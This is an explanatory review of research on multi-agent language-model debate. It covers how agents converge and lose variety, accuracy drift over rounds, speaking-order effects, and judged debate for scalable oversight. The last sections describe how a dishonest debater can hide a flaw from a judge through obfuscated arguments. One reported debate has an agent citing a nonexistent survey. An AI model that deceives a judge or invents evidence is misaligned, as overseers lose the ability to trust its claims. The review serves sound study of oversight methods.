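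This fits the idea that full solutions make agents settle. But it measures how much a solution changes over time, not how far apart the agents are, and agents that have found a good solution should also change it less.

Judging by the scores, the mixed teams sometimes settled on the wrong solution. On Difference Bases, where lower raw scores are better, their score went from 889 to 72 and then back up to 274, while debates between copies improved from 436 to 132 to 66. On the Erdős problem, the mixed teams also did slightly worse in the last round than in the second, but they finished ahead of the copies. Ann and colleagues say that all their protocols submitted the best solution from any round, which would prevent this kind of loss. A worse last round therefore can't fully explain the worse final scores.

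Sometimes convergence improves a solution. In one debate on the Difference Bases problem, an agent began with an unusual fractal-like construction but carried it out badly and scored 597. After seeing the other agent's approach, it switched to a standard construction based on triangular numbers. The group lost an original idea, but the agent's score improved to 157.

### When criticism helps

Agents can also share criticism instead of whole solutions. Based on two tasks with strict rules, Ann and colleagues argue that this helps when a fault is easy to find and fix.

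In the Knapsack task, agents choose from 50 items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A critic can add up the weights and suggest an item to remove. Debates between different models produced a valid solution in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for debates between copies of one model.

In the 3AP-Free task, models look for the largest possible set of numbers from 1 to 100 in which no three are evenly spaced, as 3, 10 and 17 are. Even a set of 20 numbers contains 1,140 groups of three, and replacing a number can create a new evenly spaced group. None of the 10 debates among different models produced a valid solution, while 6 of the 10 debates among copies of the same model did.

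The explanation is plausible, but another result from the same study doesn't fit it well. When copies of Gemini used the reviewer protocol, the share of valid solutions rose from 0% with independent sampling to 47% on Knapsack and 73% on 3AP-Free. If criticism failed whenever a fault was hard to find, it should have helped less on 3AP-Free than on Knapsack. The difficulty of finding a fault may matter mainly when one model has to repair a fault that a different model has described, but two tasks are too few to tell.

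On tasks without such rules, a critic can often offer only general advice. In 17 of 30 runs on the Erdős problem and a polynomial task, the first round of criticism made the solution worse. This never happened in 30 runs on Knapsack and 3AP-Free, though most solutions there were invalid to begin with and could hardly get worse.

### Variety between separate runs

In open-ended work, people often run a system several times to get several ideas. They then care about how much the final answers differ between runs, and each run may involve a discussion that nobody reads.

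Two studies measure this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. A program computes the cosine similarity between every pair of texts, puts the results in a table and divides every entry by the number of texts. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of this table, the score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. The score is 1 if the texts are identical, 1.38 if their similarity is 0.8, and 2 if their similarity is 0. Research proposals all resemble one another somewhat, so a score of 3 for 50 proposals doesn't mean they contain only three ideas. The score is more useful for comparing sets. Chen and colleagues found that in 87% of comparisons it agreed with expert judgments of which set was more varied.

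*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard debate with five agents and two rounds. The agents had to propose a research idea from a keyword, write an argumentative essay, solve a practical problem with a few household objects, and write creatively. Because a vote is impossible on such tasks, a judge running on the same model picked the best final answer. A much larger model then rated its quality, and Nguyen and colleagues computed the Vendi score over the final answers from five separate runs.

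The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on research ideas and practical problems. Quality is out of 100 and the highest possible variety is 5.

| Method | Ideas: quality | Ideas: variety | Problems: quality | Problems: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 2.54 | 64.2 | 1.52 |
| Best of five independent answers | 67.2 | 2.58 | 66.9 | 1.52 |
| Standard debate | 74.0 | 2.47 | 76.3 | 1.48 |
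| Debate with personas | 72.2 | 2.58 | 76.6 | 1.53 |
| Debate with both remedies | 71.5 | 3.04 | 76.4 | 1.67 |

Debate raised quality much more than choosing the best of five independent answers did. By contrast, Choi and colleagues found little benefit from discussion on factual questions, perhaps because an agent can always improve an essay but not an answer that is already right. Choosing among independent answers left variety almost unchanged, so the loss of variety in a debate comes from the discussion, not the judge's choice.

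The loss of variety was small, however. With more rounds, quality kept rising and variety kept falling. Between one round and five, the rating for research ideas rose from 69.9 to 78.0 while the Vendi score fell from 2.54 to 2.38. For practical problems, the rating rose from 67.5 to 79.4 and the Vendi score fell from 1.50 to 1.40. That trade is worthwhile for someone who needs one good answer, but may not be for someone who wants 20 different ideas.

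### Variety within a run

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the five agents differed less from one another with each round of a debate. Their prompt contributed to this, because it told agents to combine the best elements of the other ideas into a stronger one.

They argue that agents must stay different within each run for the final answers to differ between runs. Their proof is informal, and the claim can't hold in general. If five runs each ended in unanimous agreement, but on five different ideas, there would be no variety within any run and as much as possible between them. In the experiments, variety fell both within and between runs, probably because copies of the same model tend to agree on similar ideas each time.

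Chen and colleagues had agents discuss a research topic and then write one proposal together. They ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every setup, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. Within a session, the ideas became more varied over the rounds, even as the overall direction of the discussion stabilized. Proposals from separate sessions still resembled one another, so a varied discussion does not guarantee that the next run will produce something new.

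### Roles and personas

A designer can try to create variety by giving agents different roles. Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of groups and computed the Vendi score, which measures diversity, over proposals from all topics together. Groups of agents playing first-year PhD students had the most varied proposals, at 8.08, and interdisciplinary groups of agents playing experts had the least varied, at 4.65.

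In neuroscience, the experts' titles kept combining multi-scale modeling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use. The students' titles ranged from memory replay in the hippocampus to alternatives to backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks. Yet a model that graded the proposals one at a time scored the experts' proposals higher for novelty, at 8.02 out of 10 compared with 6.48 for the students'.

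In groups with a leader, collaborators often deferred. They opened messages with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions, while phrases that signal disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. In one session, the leader asked one collaborator to discuss uses of brain imaging and another to discuss its limits. Neither suggested a different direction, and the final proposal was about brain imaging for memory and decision-making disorders.

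Chen and colleagues conclude that authority reduces variety, but their numbers are less clear. Groups with a leader produced the second most varied proposals, scoring 6.93, perhaps because the leader set a somewhat different direction in each session. When all agents discussed a topic as equals, senior researchers produced more varied proposals than junior ones (3.02 versus 2.89 within a topic). The effect of a role seems to depend on the protocol, so the results don't support a general rule to use junior personas.

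Giving agents different personas also doesn't stop their answers from becoming more alike. Nguyen and colleagues assigned their five agents the roles of economist, psychologist, lawyer, doctor and historian. These agents' first answers were more varied than those of agents with identical prompts, but their answers lost variety about as fast during the debate.

### Two ways to keep agents apart

Nguyen and colleagues developed two remedies. One assigns each agent a way of thinking (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) instead of a profession, and repeats the assignment in every round's prompt. The analogical agent, for example, looks for connections with distant fields whatever the task.

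The other remedy changes what agents read. After every round, the system computes embeddings of all the answers and shows each agent only the two least similar to its own. If three agents write about weather satellites and two about urban heat, an agent in the first group is likely to read the two answers about heat, so it is less exposed to its own group's idea.

The ways of thinking gave the agents a more varied start, and selective reading slowed the decline in variety most. Together, they raised the variety of final answers by an average of 26.2% over the standard debate for Qwen3-8B and 23.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Average quality stayed about the same, although for Qwen's research ideas it fell from 74.0 to 71.5. Two people each compared the methods on 20 prompts. They found the modified debate's answers more varied on 35 of the 40 prompts. On quality, the modified debate won 9 comparisons,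 lost 10 and tied 21.

Much of the benefit may come from reading fewer answers. With the ways of thinking in place, variety on research ideas was 2.75 when agents read the two most similar answers, 2.88 when they read two random ones, and 3.04 when they read the two most distant ones. Even the lowest of these scores is above the standard debate's 2.47, though the ways of thinking account for part of this difference. Reading two answers instead of four also cut the input by about 30%, but showing each agent only one answer noticeably lowered quality.

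Some of the extra variety came from agents that ignored the request. When given a prompt for how to carry an antique lamp too big for a backpack, using the backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, an agent wrote that the lamp was "too valuable" rather than too big. It discussed the relationship between object and container but never explained how to carry the lamp. In response to a prompt for a haiku, an agent wrote an essay about haiku. Such answers have different embeddings from the others, so a system that selects for distance may favor them. Nguyen and colleagues consider the method better suited to brainstorming than to tasks with a fixed format.

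Ann and colleagues suggest sharing even less, such as scores, brief descriptions of methods or reasons for failure. This would let an agent learn that an approach has failed without copying another agent's solution. They did not test which of these works best.

### Different models and independent drafts

A group of different models starts with more variety, but debate still removes some of it. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with five agents from five model families. For research ideas, variety across runs was 3.41 for the best of five independent answers, 3.29 for standard debate and 3.91 for debate with both remedies. For practical problems, the corresponding figures were 2.89, 2.63 and 3.08. Combining different prompts with different models can therefore produce more variety than using different models alone.

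Chen and colleagues also found that, on 19 of 20 topics, groups of student agents running on a mix of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced more varied proposals than groups running only on DeepSeek-V3. The average Vendi score within a topic rose from about 2.75 to 3.40. In a smaller test with five topics, mixing models showed no benefit for student groups but a 34% increase for interdisciplinary experts. That test used 25 sessions per topic for the mixed groups and 50 for the single model, which probably lowered the mixed groups' scores, because a larger set has more room for variety.

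In Kong and colleagues' topic-free conversations, by contrast, mixing three models did not reliably help. Part of the reason may be that a research proposal draws on a model's knowledge of a field, and models differ more in that knowledge than in how they make conversation.

The timing of communication also matters, though its effect is less straightforward than the mixture-of-agents results suggest. Chen and colleagues tested a procedure from human group work in which all agents write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's. This made discussions more varied at the start. But when agents had the role of senior researchers, the final proposals from separate sessions were less varied than after an open discussion (2.67 compared with 3.13), and this was true for all 20 topics. For student agents, there was no reliable difference.

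A possible explanation is mode collapse, which would make copies of a model that work alone start every session with nearly the same ideas. In an open discussion, each agent reads the previous message before writing, and small early differences can lead sessions in different directions. Writing drafts independently preserves variety that already exists between agents, as in a team of different models, but it can't create variety among copies that would all write the same thing.

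## What additional rounds do to accuracy

When a task has a right answer, researchers can test the effect of a longer debate by scoring the group's answer after every round. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) did this for ten tasks in *Stay Focused*. Over seven rounds, some groups improved their answers, but more made them worse, a decline the researchers call problem drift.

### Scoring each round

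Their measure, FOCUS, is the change in the score from one round to the next:

FOCUSᵣ = P(ŷᵣ, y) − P(ŷᵣ₋₁, y)

Here ŷᵣ is the group's answer after round r, y is the right answer, and P is a score between 0 and 1. On a multiple-choice question P can only be 0 or 1, so FOCUS is −1 when the group switches from a right answer to a wrong one, +1 when it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. For a translation or a summary, P measures how closely the text resembles a reference text and can take any value from 0 to 1.

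The sum of the FOCUS values is the total change since round one. A debate has problem drift if this sum is negative after any round, and recovers if the sum later returns to zero or above. Suppose a group translates a sentence and gets the following scores over seven rounds.

| Round | Score | FOCUS | Total change since round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | | |
| 2 | 0.82 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
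| 4 | 0.75 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.79 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.81 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 7 | 0.77 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

This debate drifts in round three and recovers in round six. It still counts as recovered after round seven, even though its final translation is worse than its first. The definition sets no minimum size for a fall, so the total of −0.02 in round three counts as drift.

The formula can also miss harm, because it always compares a round with round one. If a group starts with a wrong answer, finds the right one in round three and loses it in round four, the total goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The debate has no problem drift by this formula, even though stopping after round three would have given the right answer.

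### Seven rounds on ten tasks

Becker and colleagues had three agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B, debate every question for seven rounds, or "turns". The same model first invented three experts to suit the question, such as a statistician or a native German speaker, and each agent played one. In every round, each agent read the current solution and either agreed with it or proposed another. The agents then voted, and the winning solution went into the next round.

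The table shows how often debates drifted and how many of those recovered. The last column combines the two figures to give the share of all debates that drifted and never recovered.

| Task | Drifted | Of these, recovered | Drifted and never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 88.6% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Translation (WMT19) | 76.3% | 8.5% | 69.8% |
| Summarizing news (XSum) | 74.6% | 19.0% | 60.4% |
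| Following instructions (IFEval) | 20.8% | 44.7% | 11.5% |
| Moral judgments (ETHICS) | 15.5% | 45.4% | 8.5% |
| Filling in a blank (WinoGrande) | 14.9% | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 13.3% | 23.3% | 10.2% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 13.1% | 25.9% | 9.7% |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 8.4% | 39.1% | 5.1% |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 6.6% | 18.5% | 5.4% |

The very high figures for the first three tasks are probably due more to the scoring than to the debates. The scoring program compares the wording of the group's text with a single reference text, so almost any edit changes the score a little, and many edits lower it. In one debate, the reference translation was "To give such a statement would be arrogant and presumptuous." The group had settled on "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" when one agent proposed "claim" instead of "statement",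 though it said the original was still suitable in general contexts. A change like this would matter little to anyone who needed the translation, but it can count as drift.

The six multiple-choice tasks are easier to interpret, because a group can drift on them only by abandoning a right answer. In an earlier version of the study, 411 of the 5,486 debates on these tasks ended with a lower score than in round one, and 286 ended with a higher one. The other 87% ended with the same score. The net loss was 125 right answers, or 2.3 percentage points.

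A split as uneven as 411 to 286 would be very rare if each change had been equally likely to help or hurt. But about 65% of the groups' answers were right, so they had nearly twice as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. They lost roughly 11% of their right answers and corrected roughly 15% of their wrong ones. The net loss therefore doesn't show that wrong arguments were more persuasive than right ones, and the same is true of the net loss in Wynn and colleagues' debates.

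On MMLU-Pro, Becker and colleagues also tried a smaller model and a different way of reaching a decision, in which the agents keep improving a shared draft without voting. Accuracy fell between rounds one and seven in all four combinations:

- Llama 3.1 70B with voting, from 60.3% to 55.7%
- Llama 3.1 70B with a shared draft, from 59.7% to 57.5%
- Qwen2 7B with voting, from 42.9% to 39.2%
- Qwen2 7B with a shared draft, from 43.6% to 41.2%

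Qwen's accuracy fell even though it started with more wrong answers than right ones, so it must have lost right answers at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. This could happen without persuasive false arguments. Questions on MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so an agent that changes its answer at random will always turn a right answer into a wrong one, but will usually turn a wrong answer into another wrong one.

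With Llama and voting, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.32 points in round two, nearly half of the total loss. It fell by another 0.98 points in round three, then by 0.27 to 0.63 points in each later round. If the debate had broken down only after a long exchange, the largest losses would have come in the later rounds.

The agents also speak in order within a round, so even in round one the second and third agents have read the first one's solution and don't answer independently. The experiment therefore measures what rounds two to seven add to a short discussion, and doesn't show whether seven rounds are worse than no discussion.

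The one result for a newer model is hard to believe. In GPT-5 mini's debates on 355 MMLU-Pro questions, 209 went from a right answer to a wrong one, 106 went from wrong to right, and 40 stayed wrong. If these figures are correct, accuracy fell from 59% to 30%, and every group that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. A fault in extracting or scoring the answers, like the one Choi and colleagues corrected on GSM8K, seems more likely.

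### How groups lose right answers

To find out what goes wrong, Becker and colleagues asked eight experts in language processing to read 170 excerpts from debates that had drifted. Each excerpt contained the round in which the score fell and the round before it. The experts could choose several labels for the same excerpt. The most common were:

- lack of progress, including repetition and circular discussion (35%)
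- poor feedback, including excessive criticism and excessive agreement (26%)
- lack of clarity, including overanalysis and insignificant changes (25%)
- failure to follow the task (21%)

In 17% of the excerpts, the experts found none of the listed problems.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether repetition accompanies lower accuracy, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The experts read only debates that had drifted. Lack of progress might be just as common in debates that go well, since a group that gives the same right answer for seven rounds must also repeat itself a good deal. Only one expert labelled each excerpt, so it is unknown whether two experts would agree on the labels.

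Additional rounds can lower the score only if the answer changes. Becker and colleagues suggest that agents who have already converged start to propose small changes, some of which do harm. Their prompt probably encouraged this, because every agent received the instruction "Improve the current solution" in every round, even when the solution was already right. An agent could reply that it agreed, but the wording implied that something needed fixing. In one biology debate, an agent accepted option B and then proposed a refinement it called "Option B-variant". The other agents voted for it, and the scoring program marked it wrong because no such option existed.

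Another group had to fill in the blank in a sentence about Jan, who dusted her dresser more often than her fan because the ____ "was easier to reach". In round one, the group correctly chose the dresser. But one agent pointed out that the fan was harder to reach, and proposed filling the blank with "fan" and changing the rest of the sentence to fit. In round two, the other two agents accepted this reasoning and the group chose the fan.

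False evidence had a similar effect in a debate about how many Chinese children aged 13 to 15 had recently been in a physical fight at school. The group had chosen the right answer, 19%. An agent playing a health researcher then cited a nonexistent 2015 survey report that gave 29%, and another agent, playing an analyst at the World Health Organization, confirmed the figure. The group still voted for 19% in that round, but all three agents agreed on 29% in the next.

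In a few debates, agents also got stuck repeating the same words. One group had correctly worked out how many ways a student could spread three lunches and three dinners over a week. In round two, one agent reopened the question and got stuck repeating a clause about Friday's lunch. Another worked out a wrong formula, then kept repeating "Correct Solution which is" followed by the formula, and the group adopted it. Repetition and error did occur together here, but the second agent made its mistake before it began repeating itself.

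The term "problem drift" suggests that agents wander away from the problem, so Becker and colleagues tested whether they do. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of each round's messages and the task description. Like accuracy, similarity fell most in round two. But across debates, changes in similarity and changes in score were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.024. Agents can abandon a right answer while staying on topic, as the group with the dresser did, and they can move away from the wording of the question because they are solving it. A designer who monitored only the distance from the topic would therefore learn very little about accuracy.

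### When the first exchange does most of the work

The results look different when researchers compare a debate's outcome with the models' initial answers. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, gave two models about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, each with a relevant social rule, and asked whether the behavior in each story was socially acceptable in that country. The models could answer yes, no or neither. Each model answered, commented on the other's answer, and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, read the debate and chose the answer.

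Ki and colleagues varied the number of rounds for one pair of models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A round here is one exchange of comments.

| | Alone | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.7% | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.9% | 76.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Final answer | | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

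The first exchange raised Gemma's accuracy by 7.8 points and Llama's by 2.8. Some of this gain may have come from answering a second time, since Gemma reached 72.5% and Llama 65.7% when they only reflected on their own answers. Further exchanges did little for Gemma's accuracy and left Llama's lower than it was after one round. The final answer was most accurate after a single round, but chance would produce differences about as large with this many stories.

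The steady final accuracy may also reflect the judge more than the debate. Gemma 2 27B answered 79.2% of the questions correctly on its own, which is close to every figure in the last row. If the debaters got worse and disagreed more often, the judge would decide more cases, which could hide much of the decline.

These results can be reconciled with those of Becker and colleagues. In both studies, accuracy stayed level or fell after the first round. Ki and colleagues found large gains from the first exchange, but Becker and colleagues start measuring after that exchange. A study can therefore find that debate helps or hurts depending on which round it uses as the baseline.

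### More rounds or more agents

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several debate methods using nine models and 13 datasets, some with images. On text, the standard debate with three agents and two rounds beat a vote among five independent answers for four of five models, but never by more than 1.3 points on average. A more combative method, in which one agent has to argue against the other for three rounds, did worse than a single direct answer for all five models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 38.2%, compared with 51.0% for the direct answer. The way agents debate can therefore matter far more than one extra round.

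They then varied the number of rounds, testing Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, whose math problems include images. Accuracy fluctuated or stayed level, and on MATH it fell slightly after the first rounds. With 500 questions per dataset, a change of one or two points could be due to chance. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from more rounds, but weak evidence of a decline.

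Adding agents seemed to help more than adding rounds. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH and from 66.6% to 70.2% on MathVista, but the rise was not steady, and five agents did slightly worse than two on MathVista. The gain may have little to do with discussion, because each extra agent also adds a vote, while an extra round only lets the same agents reconsider. A debate among five agents scored 57.0% on MATH, compared with 56.8% for a plain vote among five independent answers. On MathVista, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 66.4%.

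Li and colleagues also read 100 failed debates and assigned each failure to one of four causes. In 65 cases, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, a right answer appeared during the debate but the final step missed it. In the remaining 18, either right agents gave in to a wrong majority, or the debate deteriorated through repetition or a loss of the required format. Repetition and format problems therefore caused fewer than a fifth of the failures, but these debates were short, so the agents had little time to start repeating themselves.

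### When further rounds help

Extra rounds can also raise accuracy. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) set up debates among three agents, two running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order and read everything that came before, so only the first speaker in the first round answered independently. In a pilot test with 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, averaged over several combinations of models, the accuracy of the majority answer rose mainly between rounds one and four and changed little after that. The share of debates in which all three agents agreed also rose quickly and then levelled off.

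A mixed group has more to gain from talking than three copies of one model, because the weaker agents can learn from the stronger one. Choi and colleagues predict that expected accuracy stays constant, but only under conditions that a mixed group may not meet. The low starting point may also explain some of the gains. When agents speak in order, the round-one answer depends heavily on whoever speaks first, and some later gains may only correct for this dependence.

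Four rounds of debate did not fully correct for the effect of speaking order. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues varied only that order, across ten combinations of models and four benchmarks. Groups were right 68.8% of the time when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. When the two models had given different answers alone and the group settled on one of them, the group chose the stronger model's answer about 80% of the time if that model had spoken first and about 59% if it had spoken last. If the agents had kept weighing the arguments on their merits, four rounds should have made the order matter less than this.

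One debate shows how a group can lose a correct answer early and never recover it. The question was how engineers choose the profile of a key, the small part that locks a wheel or gear to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft when it worked alone. In the debate it spoke last, after two weaker agents had chosen the thickness of the key, and it agreed with them without mentioning its own answer. Because nobody had proposed the right answer in the debate, all three agents kept the wrong one through the three remaining rounds.

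Xu and colleagues then reran the debate with an instruction that made the stronger agent less agreeable. This time it gave the right answer in round one and explained that the key's thickness followed from the diameter. Both other agents changed their answers in round two. Across all benchmarks, the instruction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.1% in groups where the stronger agent spoke last, but slightly lowered it on algebra. Extra rounds seem most useful when the right answer is already in the discussion and at least one agent will defend it.

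### Why longer debates can look worse than they are

In many systems, the agents stop as soon as they agree, which complicates comparisons between short and long debates. Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, found that agents often agreed within two rounds but took longer over difficult examples. Long debates will therefore involve harder questions on average and end in wrong answers more often, even if the extra discussion does no harm.

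Long debates can be less accurate than short ones even when the extra rounds help, if the group spends those rounds on harder questions. Suppose a group answers 100 questions. On 80 easy ones, the agents agree in round one and are right 72 times. They debate the other 20, which are hard, for four rounds, and go from 6 right answers to 8. Someone who sorts the debates by length will find that the short ones were right 90% of the time and the long ones 40%, and may wrongly conclude that long debates damage accuracy.

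Becker reports that performance dropped in longer discussions on five of six tasks. The exception was strategic question answering, where the extra reasoning steps seemed to help. Longer discussions involved harder questions, which could explain part of the drop. In a later experiment, Becker and colleagues ran every debate for seven rounds and scored the same questions each time. They still found a loss on MMLU-Pro, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

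Becker also reports an "alignment collapse", in which agents gave worse answers to ethical questions the longer they talked. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions, so it is weaker evidence of a change in the agents' values than the name suggests. The pattern looks more like ordinary indecision than a collapse, because in the later experiment moral judgments drifted in 15.5% of debates, only slightly more often than fill-in-the-blank questions, and had the highest recovery rate of all ten tasks.

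Longer discussions were not always worse. When Becker limited which messages the agents could see, they needed more rounds to agree but performed about as well.

A graph can exaggerate a decline in a similar way. Becker and colleagues plot the debates that got worse separately from those that improved. Accuracy in the first group falls to zero because a multiple-choice debate that ends worse than it began must end with a wrong answer. The average over all debates, which shows what a designer should expect, falls only slightly.

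Long debates can also lower accuracy because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the agents receive the whole transcript in every round, it may outgrow the window, and the software may then cut off the oldest text, which could include the question itself. The drop in accuracy would then come from the missing text rather than from the discussion itself. Researchers can test for this by repeating the debate with a larger window or shorter messages and checking whether the drop disappears.

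The context window can't explain the losses in the seven-round experiment, because each message was limited to 1,024 tokens and agents read only the previous round and the solution that had won the vote, a few thousand tokens at most. But this short memory may itself have caused losses. If an agent showed in round two why an objection was wrong, the others could no longer read its argument in round four, when someone might raise the objection again. Agents that could read the whole debate might drift less, or they might just have more text to repeat, but the experiment didn't test this.

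### Beyond ten rounds

Seven rounds is already long for a debate with scored answers. Ki et al. and Choi et al. stopped at five, and Estornell and Liu ran ten. Kong et al. ran conversations for hundreds of rounds, but their agents had no question to answer, so there was no accuracy to measure. There is therefore very little evidence about accuracy after ten rounds.

These debates are too short to reliably predict accuracy in longer ones. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's accuracy fell by an average of about 0.45 points per round from round four to round seven. If that continued, another 20 rounds would lower accuracy by about 9 points. But most of those losses are no larger than the variation between runs, and the decline might just as well stop once all the agents hold the same answer and keep repeating it. The debate would then become more repetitive without becoming less accurate. Testing this would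 require running the same questions for 50 or 100 rounds, scoring every round, and making sure that the agents could still read the question.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to limit debates to a small, fixed number of rounds. In the 5,486 multiple-choice debates, stopping after round one would have avoided 411 losses and given up 286 gains, for a net benefit of 2.3 percentage points. It would also have cut the number of messages per debate from 21 to 3.

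The saving in reading can be even larger. When three agents each read all three messages from the previous round, a seven-round debate involves 54 message readings. If they read the whole transcript every round, the total is 189, with each agent reading 18 earlier messages in the last round alone. Stopping after two rounds would reduce both totals to 9.

A fixed limit also stops debates that would have improved. Becker and colleagues estimate that limiting debates to one round would miss improvements in 4% to 38% of examples. On the multiple-choice tasks, a perfect rule that kept every gain and prevented every loss would score about 5 points higher than stopping after round one and about 7.5 points higher than always running seven rounds. These are the largest gains possible on those tasks for a rule that chooses between the first and last answers, and achieving them would require the answer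 key.

A system without the answer key can stop when the agents agree. This uses less computation on easy questions and leaves more rounds for hard ones. It would also keep agents from changing a solution they have all accepted. However, in the debate about school fights, the agents all agreed only after they had moved to the wrong figure, and in the debate about keys, they agreed on the wrong answer in round one. Stopping at agreement would have reduced computation in both cases, but both answers would still have been wrong.

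## Long debates before a judge

In judged debate, an agent wins by convincing a judge that its opponent is wrong, so it has a reason to keep objecting. This should make the agents less likely to settle on a wrong answer together. Judged debate is intended for scalable oversight, in which a person or a weaker model supervises models that know more or reason better. A developer could use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, so any systematic error in the verdicts would affect what the debaters learn.

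### Why the theory needs many rounds

The argument for debate is that a judge can settle a question too large to check by checking one small part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the judge can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to say how many of the primes are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

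A debate that stopped after three rounds would not settle the matter, because the disputed range would still contain about 125,000 numbers. But the number of rounds needed grows slowly with the size of the problem, and Irving and colleagues argue that many long arguments can be split in the same way. Alice states the conclusion of the first half of the argument, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. An argument with 1,000 steps would take about ten rounds.

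Irving and colleagues also prove that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long. With a fixed number of rounds, the proof covers a class that is probably smaller. They present the result as an analogy, because the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake.

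A loss of quality in later rounds would therefore be more serious here than in a cooperative debate, where most of the benefit often comes from the first exchange. In the prime example, Bob has to choose the right half 20 times in a row. He reaches the false claim in 82% of debates if he is right 99% of the time, but in only 36% if he is right 95% of the time.

Irving and colleagues tested only a much shorter game. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a third program, the judge. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7%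 with four. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas a language model can invent evidence.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob can win the prime-counting debate only if he knows which half is wrong. In an obfuscated argument, Alice splits her claim into parts so that one is false, but neither she nor Bob can feasibly work out which.

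*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, but Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob learns from a fast test that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take impossibly long. He therefore knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which. If he guesses wrong, he disputes a true claim and loses.

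Further rounds reduce Bob's chances. He has a one in ten chance of picking the right range, and if Alice splits that range into ten as well, his chance of getting both choices right is one in 100. To the judge, the debate looks the same as one in which Alice's argument is sound and Bob objects without good reason.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each part of Alice's argument is true, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. If he knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one, he can give each a probability of 0.9. Alice can't show that any one estimate is wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's probability will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts, which is 0.01 for ten parts.

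The reply is a mathematical proof that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the estimates for its parts don't change the conclusion much. An argument that fails if any one of thousands of uncertain steps is wrong may not meet this condition. The proof doesn't show that training will produce debaters that play this well.

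Most experiments with language models don't split the argument into smaller claims. Anthropic (2023), in an update on its debate research, describes a debate with a single transcript, in which the judge considers the entire argument. It expected this format to be less brittle, but thought some questions would require enormous resources to resolve and others might be impossible. The experiments below mostly use a similar format with a few rounds, so they test whether hearing an opponent helps a judge, not whether a long chain of disputes leads to the truth.

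### When only the debaters have read the text

Early experiments with human debaters and judges used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Debates of one or two rounds did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attributed this partly to the length of their debates, which ended only when the judge chose to end them. But their judges could also ask questions and had no access to the story, so the effect of length alone is unclear.

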